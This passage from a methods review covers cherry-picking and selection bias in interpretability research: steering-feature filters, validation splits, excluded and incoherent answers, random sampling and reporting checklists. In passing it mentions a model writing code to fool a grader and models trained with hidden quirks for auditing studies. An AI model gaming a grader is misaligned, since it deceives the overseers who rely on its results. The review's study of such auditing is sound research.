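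A judge model read DAFI's findings and assessed whether each feature would steer well. Liu and colleagues compared this filter with the output-score filter. Both filters selected from the same steered texts, with the same ratings, so differences in prompts, strengths or judges can't explain the gap between them.

Without a filter, the average score was 0.140. The area under DAFI's curve was 23.2% larger than the unfiltered baseline's and 30.5% larger than the output-score filter's, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

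Liu and colleagues do not treat this as a refutation of the earlier result. They used a smaller model, a different judge, different instructions and a different rule for choosing the strength. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because the first experiment by Arad and colleagues included the same small model and found a clear gain. That experiment counted tokens, whereas AxBench's judge also scores fluency and relevance. Liu and colleagues report that features with high output scores in this model often failed to produce fluent, relevant text. This suggests that the shared token list accounts for part of the original gain.

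The area under the curve gives every level of coverage the same weight, which may not suit the reader. Someone who needs 25 good features out of 500 cares only about the first 5% of the curve, where each average comes from too few pairs to be reliable. A team should therefore report the number of features and a confidence interval at several points along the curve.

Filtering also has to be worth the resources it uses. DAFI used about 760,000 tokens per feature, or 380 million for 500 features. Arad and colleagues spent $65 on having a judge model rate the steered texts for their AxBench test. A team that only wants features that steer well might do better to steer with every feature and see which ones work.

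### Filters that predict success and filters that measure it

A team can filter features by predicting steering success from information about each feature, or by measuring success on steered text. Keeping features because they did well on the test prompts inflates their scores, so the team has to score the survivors again on fresh prompts. Predicting success without using the test results doesn't cause this inflation.

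A team can also test whether a predictive filter works on new features. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) did this by steering with 300 features from each of four models. Duan recorded whether each feature pushed the output in a consistent direction across contexts, and how many other features it disturbed for a given effect. Duan then trained a regression to predict both from statistics that require no steering, such as how many other features point in similar directions.

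Duan ranked features that the regression hadn't seen and tested the best- and worst-ranked ones on fresh text. In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to be clean were more consistent and less disruptive. In Pythia-70M they were reliably better only on consistency, and in Llama-3.1-8B only on disruption. In Gemma-2-2B there was a partial benefit, again only on disruption.

The main comparison is between the top and bottom of the ranking, so the gap is probably larger than the gain over choosing features at random. The most useful statistics also differed between models, so a team using this filter on another model will probably have to steer with some of that model's features first to train the regression.

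Other filters predict which concepts a model can be steered towards at all. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applies a model's output matrix to its activations at each layer and checks how often the top token is already the correct answer. Across 24 concepts in five models, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

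This result depends on how Billa chose the concepts. On an earlier and more varied set of tasks, including arithmetic and geography, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. Those tasks differed in prompt format and number of possible answers, which could have hidden a real relationship, so Billa built new tasks with two answer classes each, balanced groups and consistent templates. The paper reports this openly, and removing such differences makes sense for studying how models represent concepts. But a team with an ordinary mixture of concepts can't count on a correlation of 0.86.

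### Passing random candidates through the same filter

When a filter selects candidates by how well they succeed, almost any that pass will look good. A same-filter control puts random or baseline candidates through the same filter to show how much of the score comes from the filtering.

A standard steering vector often mixes several concepts. A vector for medical text, for example, might push one answer towards cell biology and another towards clinical trials. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) wanted to split such vectors into directions with a single, consistent effect. They paired activations from two datasets, subtracted one from the other in each pair, and trained a small SAE on the differences. This gave 16 candidate directions in each of eight settings, one for each combination of two datasets, two models and two layers.

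To filter the candidates, a judge model then compared steered and unsteered answers and described what each direction seemed to do, and other judges checked that the description was relevant to the dataset. The researchers steered the model on 128 further instructions, and a judge rated from 0 to 2 how well each answer matched the description. Directions that averaged above 1 went to a final vote, which removed those that overlapped.

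The researchers scored the surviving directions on another 128 instructions. A judge named the main concept that steering had added to each answer, and the score was the average similarity between these names, so a direction that always adds talk of cell signalling scores high. The surviving directions scored higher than the standard vector in seven of the eight settings.

But the filter had already kept only directions that had much the same effect on many instructions, so those that passed would tend to score well wherever they came from. Hiramatsu and colleagues therefore replaced the SAE's directions with 16 differences drawn at random from the training data in each setting, and put them through the same stages. The table gives the average scores and, in brackets, the number of directions that passed.

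| Setting | Standard vector | SAE directions | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) |
| Medical, Qwen, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) |
| Medical, Llama, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) |
| Medical, Llama, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) |
| Safety, Qwen, layer 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.549 (2) |
| Safety, Qwen, layer 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.230 (1) |
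| Safety, Llama, layer 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.276 (2) |
| Safety, Llama, layer 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | none |

Random differences survived the filter in seven settings, and the survivors beat the standard vector in five of them. Averaged over the seven, the standard vector scored 0.235, the random survivors 0.298 and the SAE survivors 0.419. By this rough measure, the random survivors achieved about a third of the SAE survivors' gain over the standard vector.

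The SAE's survivors still scored higher than the random ones in six of the seven settings. Of the SAE's 128 candidates, 36 passed, compared with 13 of the 128 random candidates. A team would therefore get almost three times as many usable directions from the SAE for the same number of candidates.

The control can't show how much the filter raised either score, because the paper gives no average for the 92 SAE directions or the 115 random differences that failed. If random differences are normally much less consistent than the standard vector, the filter had a larger effect than the table suggests. The random averages are also imprecise, because six of the seven are based on only one or two differences that passed. The random candidates were differences between activations from the same data, so directions made of pure noise might pass less often. Testing some would show how often the filter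 passes meaningless directions.

A second comparison in the paper suggests that the advantage isn't specific to SAEs. It replaced the SAE with singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in data, and kept the rest of the procedure unchanged. The surviving directions were more consistent than the SAE's in five of the eight settings, although they often represented different concepts.

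Hiramatsu and colleagues argue that the filter is part of their method, not something they applied to the results afterwards. They present the scores as an existence proof that the method can find directions more consistent than the standard vector, not that every direction it produces is more consistent. This defence is fair, because anyone who uses the method will also run the filter, and the final scores come from fresh instructions, so luck alone doesn't explain the selected directions' scores. But the comparison with the standard vector is still unfair, because that is a single vector that nobody selected. The filtered random differences are a better baseline for measuring what the SAE contributes.

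The paper also shows how the share of directions kept can help readers interpret a rising score. In one setting, the researchers increased the number of SAE directions from 32 to 64 and then 128. The average consistency of the directions that passed the filter rose from 0.478 to 0.538 and then 0.559. The share that passed stayed between 25% and 28%, so the filter did not simply become more selective.

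In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested whether the 100 features that rank highest on common statistical measures are the best ones to steer with. They kept the top 50, replaced the other 50 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the mixed sets did better than the top 100, which they took as direct evidence that better combinations exist. But the best of 32 random sets will usually score about two standard deviations above their average, even if the sets differ only by luck. Retesting the winning sets on new prompts would show whether they are really better.

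### Choosing the strength and the layer

Choosing the strength that scores best on the test prompts inflates the score, just as choosing the best feature does, but usually by less. There are fewer strengths to choose from, and their scores tend to be correlated because the team tests them all on the same prompts.

Suppose five neighbouring steering strengths all have a true success rate of 60%, and the team tests each on the same 50 prompts. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 7 points. If the errors were independent, the highest measured rate would be 68% on average. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it would be about 66%, which is still enough to put a method ahead of a rival whose strength was fixed in advance. With the same correlation and 500 prompts, it would be about 62%.

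The remedy is to make these choices on a validation set, a separate group of prompts used for nothing else. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used 40% of each dataset to build a vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for the test. The best layer was almost the same for many datasets, so they used one layer per model in all later experiments. A layer chosen once for all datasets is much less likely to look best by chance than one chosen separately for each.

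A team that wants a different strength for each concept needs validation prompts for each concept. In their AxBench test, Arad and colleagues had ten instructions per concept. They used five to choose among 14 strengths and the other five to calculate the score. This keeps lucky selection from inflating the score, but five instructions are few for choosing among that many strengths. Some features will have got a poor strength, so more careful tuning might raise the scores. The researchers describe no such split for their earlier experiment with the 50 openings.

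The rule for choosing the strength affects the test score, even when the team chooses and tests on separate prompts. In the DAFI study, Liu and colleagues tried two rules on the same steered texts. One picked the strength rated best by the same judge used in the test, and the average test score was 0.140. The other followed Arad and colleagues in dividing the number of concept-related tokens by a measure of how unnatural the text is, and the average was 0.105. The first rule scored higher because it selects for the ratings used in the test. Luck doesn't explain the gap, since both averages come from instructions that weren't used to choose the strength. Changing the rule raised the score by a third, more than the 23% gain from DAFI's filter. Two steering methods are therefore comparable only if the team tunes both by the same rule.

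Some measures don't require choosing a single strength. Tan and colleagues steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured success by the slope of the effect. Hiramatsu and colleagues fixed a weak, an intermediate and a strong setting for each model and layer, then reported one of their consistency measures at all three.

A team can also choose the layer without looking at any steered output. Billa steered at the layer where the output matrix already recovers the most correct answers. On four of five tasks, this worked as well or nearly as well as steering at the best layer found afterwards. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect when Billa tried to turn "London" into "Paris" in two models. If a team fixes a default layer in advance and steering fails, the cause may be the layer rather than the method.

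### Prompts that move the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average and still push the model in the wrong direction on many individual prompts. Tan and colleagues first showed this at scale, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy and willingness to be corrected. For each question, they measured how steering changed the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers. The effect varied widely within every dataset. In several, steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the questions.

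Part of the variation came from how the answers were presented rather than from the behaviour. On some datasets the vector worked much better when the intended answer was labelled A, and on others when it was labelled B. Whether the intended answer was "Yes" or "No" also mattered. The researchers had balanced these labels in the data used to build the vectors, so balancing that data doesn't solve the problem. A test in which "Yes" was always the intended answer could give a substantially different score, even if nobody had dropped prompts for doing badly.

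In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which builds on this work, Braun (2025) looked for the causes of unreliable steering in 36 of these behaviours with Llama 2. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Two properties of the training data predicted which behaviours would steer reliably. Each training pair gives a difference between activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. When the individual differences pointed in much the same direction as the average, steering had a larger effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two answers formed distinct clusters along the steering vector. Braun measured this separation by dividing the distance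 between the clusters' averages by their typical spread.

Better training prompts did not help much. Braun tried seven ways of writing them, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they still shifted the model's answers the wrong way on 29% to 43% of questions. This is probably because some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model, though the evidence is correlational and comes from 36 datasets in one model.

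A team can calculate both predictors before steering, so it could use them to drop unpromising behaviours. Its claim would then cover only behaviours that the model represents consistently. The predictors can't justify dropping individual test questions, because they describe a whole dataset.

Averages hide these differences between prompts. Suppose one vector moves 70% of prompts by +1 and the other 30% by −0.5, while a second vector moves every prompt by 0.55. Both have the same average effect, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55, but a user would find them very different because the first makes the behaviour worse on almost a third of requests. If the team testing the first vector keeps only the prompts that improved, it reports an effect of 1, nearly double the full-sample figure, and leaves out the harmful cases.

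Keeping only the prompts that respond can make a useless vector look effective. Suppose a vector has no effect on average, and its effects on individual prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the prompts will move the right way by chance, and their average shift will be about 0.8. So if half of the prompts in a dataset move the wrong way, the vector may be no better than a random direction on that dataset. Steering with a few random vectors of the same length would show what share of prompts moves the wrong way by chance.

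The problem also arises beyond steering vectors. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes an SAE feature that seemed important for the indirect object task over the whole dataset but was involved only in prompts with one of the two possible name orders. The note recommends reporting the variance along with the average, and checking how much of that variance a suspected factor explains. In the discussion below the note, its author considers removing cases until the variance is small, but warns that this soon starts to look like searching for a good result.

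The team can legitimately restrict the prompts if it uses a rule that can be applied before steering. If it suspects that a vector works only on questions with a certain format, it can find the pattern on validation prompts, write down the rule, and use it to select new prompts. The claim then covers questions of that format, and a user can tell in advance whether a request qualifies. "Prompts that responded" doesn't work as a rule, because nobody can identify those prompts without testing steering on them first.

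### Incoherent answers

Steering strength largely determines how many answers are incoherent. Liu and colleagues found that texts from Gemma-2-2B consisted mostly of repeated tokens at steering factors of 3 and above. If a team then excludes incoherent answers, raising the strength changes both what the model writes and which prompts count toward the score.

The way a test handles broken answers can change which steering strength looks best. *Conditional misalignment* deletes them, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* counts them as failures, and AxBench combines fluency with its other ratings. A hypothetical test with 100 prompts illustrates the effect, assuming that every broken answer repeats the target concept.

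| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken answers | 2 | 15 | 70 |
| Coherent answers with the concept | 30 | 55 | 27 |
| Score if the team deletes broken answers | 31% | 65% | 90% |
| Score if it counts them as failures | 30% | 55% | 27% |
| Harmonic mean of the concept rate and the coherence rate | 48% | 77% | 46% |

A team that deletes broken answers would choose the strong setting and report 90%, although that setting gives a usable answer to only 27 prompts in 100. A validation set doesn't help, because the strong setting would also look best on the validation prompts. Counting broken answers as failures favours the medium setting.

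The harmonic mean also favours the medium setting, but its value of 77% is well above the 55% of prompts that got a coherent answer with the concept. This is because the team averages each rating over all the answers before combining the averages, so the concept in one answer can make up for its absence in another. Arad and colleagues calculate their AxBench scores this way, averaging each rating over five instructions first. If the team instead takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages, an incoherent answer gets zero, and the medium setting scores 55%. Averaging first can never give a lower score than combining first, so scores from papers that use different orders aren't comparable.

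Some papers report success and fluency separately, as Liu, Wang and Zou do for two of their three tasks. When they steered the sentiment of text from Llama 2, one way of choosing features raised the success rate from 38% to 60% and lowered the fluency score from 4.43 to 3.98. Another reached 66% with a fluency of 4.26, which was better than the first on both measures. Separate scores make such cases easy to judge, but they don't settle which method is better when one succeeds more often and the other produces more fluent text. An average fluency score can also hide a few completely broken answers among many good ones.

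Counting broken answers as failures is the best default for claims about what users will get, and it doesn't require weighting different ratings. The score on coherent answers only is useful for understanding a method, since it helps show whether steering fails because the vector has too little effect or because the text becomes incoherent. Multiplying this score by the share of answers that are coherent gives the score over all prompts. In the strong setting, 30% of answers are coherent and 90% of those succeed, so the overall score is 27%.

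## Testing methods on cases their authors did not choose

A team that tunes its steering strength on separate prompts still chooses which prompts, features and models to test. The strongest check is to select cases by a rule the method's authors don't control and score every case selected. This matters because hand-picked cases can be easier than others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that circuit researchers deliberately picked tasks that were simple to define and study, and that attempts at arbitrary circuits have gone less well.

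### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted in a model. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, ran each model on 4,714 prompts, about nine in ten of them from real chatbot conversations, and sampled 30 responses per prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour. It then edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

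Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused most of the errors.

For each test question, a predictor, also a language model, read the conversation and estimated the probability that one of these edits would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Some predictors could also query a tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about another model's activations), a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words) and an SAE with labelled features. The table gives each predictor's AUROC on the questions about Gemma.

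| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. More tool calls didn't help, and neither did having a model spend a night optimising each tool's prompts. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output made the cause explicit for only 3 of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

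The predictors did use the outputs. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted "no effect" more often. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. If only a fifth of the edits had mattered, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 74% to 77%, and the tool would have looked helpful. But a predictor could get a similar gain by guessing "no effect" more often.

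CHIVE selects cases too. It keeps behaviours that a model rates as unexpected and that occur in at least 30% of responses, and it drops investigations whose explanation a judge finds poorly supported. It also drops edits with a middling effect (15 to 50 points). For Gemma, this produced 4,433 questions. Of these, 1,294 (29%) remained after balancing the answers and filtering out vague causes, edits that didn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once.

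Karvonen and colleagues reran the test on all 4,433 questions and again found no benefit from the tools, so those last filters don't explain the result. But the preference for unexpected behaviour affects both sets. In a blog post about the study, they note that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes. Anthropic uses these tools on more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. Such behaviour may have clearer representations in the activations.

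Removing the filters did change another result. The researchers had trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. On the filtered questions, the larger trained model did about as well as Opus (a difference in AUROC of 0.013, with a confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.035). On all the questions, its AUROC was 0.033 higher (0.021 to 0.044). Training had helped most with vague causes, which the filter removed, so the curated test understated how well the method worked.

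All four testers also co-wrote the paper on activation oracles, so they were not independent of the tools. The procedure limits their influence by selecting cases from prompts and responses without using the tools. Their taste still affected the selection, because they repeatedly reviewed the flagged prompts by hand and adjusted the screening until it produced interesting and varied behaviours.

Supporters of these tools can object that the tools are mainly used to suggest explanations, not to judge them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They described each behaviour to two Claude models trained before the cases appeared, and both models named the cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. However,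 because these cases were published, they are probably among the tool's more impressive ones.

### Successful examples in genomics

Genomics researchers use interpretability methods to find which parts of a DNA sequence a model relies on. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers in this field. They found that 86% used a single interpretability method. Most papers reported only one to three cases in which an explanation matched known biology, typically without disclosing whether the researchers had examined other cases.

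Zhou and colleagues then tested five methods on three models that predict where transcription factors (proteins that regulate genes) bind to DNA. Each method scores the importance of every position in a sequence. The researchers took the stretch with the highest total importance and measured how much of it overlapped with the known binding site, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Their data included about 88,800 sequences with known sites.

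The results depended heavily on the transcription factor. On one model, every method had a median overlap above 0.5 for CTCF, which binds to a long, distinctive pattern. For MAX and GATA1 the medians were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and for SP1 and TBP most sequences scored close to zero. The methods also disagreed, and across all the models the importance scores from even the most similar pair had an average rank correlation of only 0.37.

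A paper on SP1 could still have shown convincing examples. There were 1,808 SP1 sequences with known sites, so if a method located the site in 5% of them, its authors would have about 90 successes to choose from.

Zhou and colleagues also hand-picked the five transcription factors, with CTCF and MAX as easy cases and the other three as stress tests, so the study doesn't estimate how well the methods work on a typical transcription factor. MAX turned out to be much harder than they had expected.

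Low overlap may reflect what the model learned rather than a failure of the interpretability method. SP1 binds in regions rich in the DNA letters G and C, and a model might predict binding from that composition without using the site. To check, the researchers masked the positions that each method ranked highest. For SP1 and TBP, the predictions mostly stayed the same, which suggests that the methods had also missed what the model relied on.

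### The choice of test model

Researchers often test tools on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known quirk. This gives the test a right answer, but how they train the model can determine how easy the quirk is to find.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

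With activation oracles, an investigator model that didn't know the quirk identified it 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then trained 96 more models (students) on text generated by models with a quirk (teachers), a process called distillation. Students of the trained teachers showed the quirks about as often as their teachers did, but the investigator's accuracy fell to 16.3%. Its accuracy was 28.9% for students whose teachers had learned from example conversations and 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If a benchmark used only one of these training methods, the same tool could look moderately useful or almost useless, depending on the method.

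Which training method was easiest to interpret depended on the quirk and the base model. Chance in training probably doesn't explain the differences, because the scores barely changed when the researchers retrained the baking models with the data in a different order.

Szablewski and colleagues left some submarine models out of the main results because an investigator could often guess the quirk from ordinary outputs. This is reasonable for measuring what a tool adds to reading outputs, but it could have lowered the averages, because these models may also have been the easiest for the tools. By contrast, the main comparison of activation oracles uses the better of two layers for each model, which raises the scores.

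Running more prompts doesn't make up for testing few models. Suppose a tool's accuracy varies between models with a standard deviation of 25 points. Testing five randomly chosen models leaves a margin of error of about 31 points, however many prompts the team runs on each. Testing 60 models would reduce it to about 6. Even these margins are optimistic because the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out. Developers build most of them for particular research or commercial purposes.

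A team that trains its own test models can at least choose their behaviour at random. The benchmark *Pando* (2026) samples a decision rule for each test model and trains the model to follow it. However, every rule turns ten named fields into a yes-or-no answer, so the results may not carry over to messier behaviour.

### Hit rates and randomly drawn examples

If each case takes hours of expert work, a team may not be able to score hundreds of them, but it can still publish a hit rate, the share of attempts that succeeded. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a hit rate of about a quarter for Anthropic's attribution graphs. It also reports signs that the model planned its rhymes in about half of the poems the team investigated.

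A hit rate helps readers plan their own work. At one success in four, someone with similar prompts should expect to try four for each success, and would need to try 11 for a 95% chance of at least one. But Lindsey and colleagues say the rate is hard to quantify precisely. It also depends on a judgement about what counts as a success, and it covers only prompts they had decided to try.

They defend their case studies as existence proofs and argue that a microscope is valuable for the discoveries it makes possible, but someone deciding whether to use the method also needs to know how often it works. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen reviewed later replications by several groups and report that the graphs are generally sensible. They also report "many cases" in which unexplained components block the analysis, but don't give a count, which would have been more useful.

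Automation makes it easier to count how often a method works. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group related features, which people usually do slowly by hand. On questions that take two steps to reach a capital city, their pipeline found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. This is a clear hit rate, but researchers already expected to find that step in this task. They also annotated 1,000 graphs of text from Wikipedia and had a judge model pick out interesting ones for people to review. Reviewing a random 100 of the 1,000 as well would show how often the annotations make sense on ordinary text.

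Papers can choose their examples at random too. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) studies whether SAE features activate on new text written to trigger them. It shows eight randomly drawn features from each of two groups, plus all eight of the features that had convincing descriptions but never responded to the new text. Karvonen and colleagues published 20 randomly chosen investigations alongside four they had picked by hand.

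In the main experiment of *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers chose eight features that were easy to interpret by eye, such as landing gear, and tested each one only on the 50 image patches where it was most active. This can show that such features influence the model's predictions, but not how many other features do, or what these eight do when they are weakly active.

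### Why a score falls on new cases

A method may score lower in an independent test because the cases are no longer hand-picked, because the new task is harder, or because the scoring is stricter. In the 2025 re-evaluations of knowledge editing, stricter scoring accounted for most of the drop.

The tools that failed in CHIVE had helped investigators find planted quirks in earlier studies. CHIVE changed the kind of behaviour, the question and the way of choosing cases at once, so its result doesn't show that anyone cherry-picked the earlier tests. The genomics study is easier to interpret because it used one measure throughout. The gap between CTCF and SP1 comes from the task. If the paper showed only successes, readers wouldn't see how much a successful SP1 example differs from the typical SP1 sequence.

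A team can separate the causes by changing one part of the test at a time. The table gives an example for the formal-tone vector, using invented figures.

| Test | Success rate | Reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Published result on hand-picked prompts | 80% | |
| Same prompts, run again | 76% | Some prompts had succeeded by luck |
| Random prompts from the same pool | 66% | The hand-picked prompts were easier |
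| Random requests from users | 58% | The new pool is harder |
| Same requests, with broken answers counted as failures | 45% | The scoring is stricter |

When the changes are made in this order, removing the curation accounts for 14 of the 35 points, and the harder task and stricter scoring account for the other 21. Rerunning the original prompts first also reveals differences in the set-up, as it did when Arad and colleagues reran AxBench.

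### How to draw a random sample

The team first lists every case its claim covers, such as all the prompts in a dataset or all the SAE features that ever activate, and publishes the list with the code that will shuffle it. Someone outside the team then supplies the random seed, because a team that picks its own can try several and keep the one that gives the best results, and readers are unlikely to notice. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes that even with strong transparency, cherry-picking can look the same as ordinary variation. Reproducing a team's stated procedure doesn't prove that the team tried no alternatives.

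The sample size depends on how precise the result needs to be. For a success rate p and a margin of error w, with 95% confidence, the team needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

| Margin of error | Cases needed if the rate is near 50% | Cases needed if it is near 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 35 |
| 5 points | 385 | 139 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 385 |

If the team has no idea what the rate will be, it should use the middle column. The length of the full list hardly matters when the list is long, so 385 features are enough whether an SAE has 50,000 features or a million. For a short list, the team can divide the sample size n by 1 + (n − 1)/N, where N is the length of the list. With 450 prompts and a 5-point margin, this reduces the sample from 385 to 208.

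If the team is averaging graded scores, it replaces p(1 − p) with the variance of the scores, which it can estimate from a small pilot. *C²R* (2026) compares ways of training SAEs and scores the interpretability of 128 features sampled from each SAE. If those scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin would be about 0.035 for each average and about 0.05 for the difference between two SAEs, so smaller differences could easily go unnoticed.

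Sometimes people have to read every case, and hundreds are too many to read. A random sample of 59 cases still has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given problem that affects 5% of the full list.

If an important group is rare, the team can sample each group separately and weight the results by the groups' real sizes. Suppose 5% of an SAE's features are very active, and 70% of those are interpretable, compared with 30% of the rest. If the team samples 100 features from each group, a simple average gives 50%, while weighting by group size gives 32%, the rate for all features. But if the very active features account for half of all activations, the chance that a randomly chosen activation comes from an interpretable feature is 50%. The team should decide beforehand whether its claim is about features or activations.

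Zhou and colleagues recommend the same approach for choosing which explanations to test in a laboratory. They say researchers should sample at random from the whole range of importance scores, not just the high ones, and register their choices before the experiments begin.

Once the sample is drawn, the team works through it in order and keeps every case. Replacing an awkward case with the next one on the list would bring back the selection that the random draw removed. If time runs out, the team can stop early and report a wider margin of error, because the first 100 cases in a shuffled list are also a random sample. The team must not use the score to decide when to stop.

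## Reporting exclusions and checking a published score

A team that has scored its whole sample still has to tell readers how it got from the cases it drew to the final percentage. Researchers in medicine, animal studies and psychology have written rules for this. Machine learning conferences have checklists too, but the current one at NeurIPS, a leading conference, has no question about excluded test cases.

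### What existing checklists require

The most detailed rules are for clinical trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items to report and includes a diagram that tracks patients through the trial. For each group, researchers must report how many patients they assigned, treated and analysed, and how many they lost or excluded after assignment, with reasons. They must also define who is in each analysis and explain how they handled missing data, both of which are new requirements in the 2025 version. They must disclose any changes they made to an analysis after the trial began and explain why.

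STARD, the checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, is the closest match for tests of probes. In *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) explain that authors must describe how they handled indeterminate results, which are neither positive nor negative. These can make up as much as 40% of a test's results, and ignoring them can bias the accuracy estimate unless they occur at random. One appendicitis study counted every indeterminate result as an error, much as a steering team might count incoherent answers as failures. Cohen and colleagues also warn against excluding patients on whom a test is known to work badly. For example, exercise ECGs can look too accurate in studies that leave out people taking beta blockers.

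Under the ARRIVE guidelines for animal research (Percie du Sert, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting animal research*), authors should describe their exclusion criteria, state whether they set them in advance, and explain every missing animal or data point. If they excluded nothing, they have to state that too. They should also give absolute numbers, such as 10/20 instead of 50%. Percie du Sert and colleagues reprint a good example from a stroke experiment, in which readers can account for all 72 rats in both analyses. The researchers excluded 13 rats for four listed reasons and measured brain damage in the other 59. They had killed three of these too early by mistake, so the analysis of behaviour covered 56.

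In psychology, *A 21 Word Solution* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2012) proposed a much shorter rule, a single disclosure sentence for authors to put in their papers. In that sentence (reproduced in Replication Index's *The R-Index of Simmons et al.’s 21 Word Solution*, 2014), authors declare that they have reported how they chose their sample size, "all data exclusions (if any)", and all their manipulations and measures. The same three psychologists had asked for more in Simmons et al. (2011), which listed six requirements for authors. The fifth, quoted in Discover magazine, requires authors who eliminate observations to also report the results with those observations included.

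*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning. Researchers use it to report the population their claim is about, the list from which they drew their data, and any samples they excluded, with a rationale. If researchers exclude samples, Kapoor and colleagues say the claim should be about the subset that remains. The checklist is for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, not for papers that introduce new machine learning methods. Many interpretability papers do some of both. A claim that a circuit explains how GPT-2 completes a sentence is a scientific claim about GPT-2, even if the paper mainly introduces a way to find circuits.

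The NeurIPS (2026) paper template includes a checklist of 16 questions. Authors state whether their main claims match the paper's scope, whether they have disclosed enough to reproduce the results, and how others can get the raw and processed data. They should also disclose whether the project used more computing than the paper reports, such as on failed experiments. An author could mention exclusions under several of these questions, but could also drop 40% of the prompts and answer all 16 truthfully without mentioning it.

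### Evidence that checklists change practice

Clinical trials again have the most evidence. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trial reports were more complete on 25 of the 27 CONSORT checklist items in journals that endorsed the checklist than in journals that didn't. The review can't prove that the checklist was the cause, because endorsing journals may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors.

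A comparison within one journal avoids part of this problem. *Has the quality of reporting improved* compared 39 papers that the journal Radiology published in 2015 with 27 from 2019, when STARD was mandatory there. The share that explained how patients were selected, whether as a consecutive, random or convenience series, rose from 56% to 93%. The share that gave eligibility criteria barely changed, from 82% to 85%. The samples are small and other things may have changed between those years, but a 37-point rise is too large to attribute to chance.

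Other surveys of STARD are less encouraging. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found that fewer than 20% of 114 papers in European Radiology explained how indeterminate results were handled. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, and only five of the studies cited the checklist in their methods.

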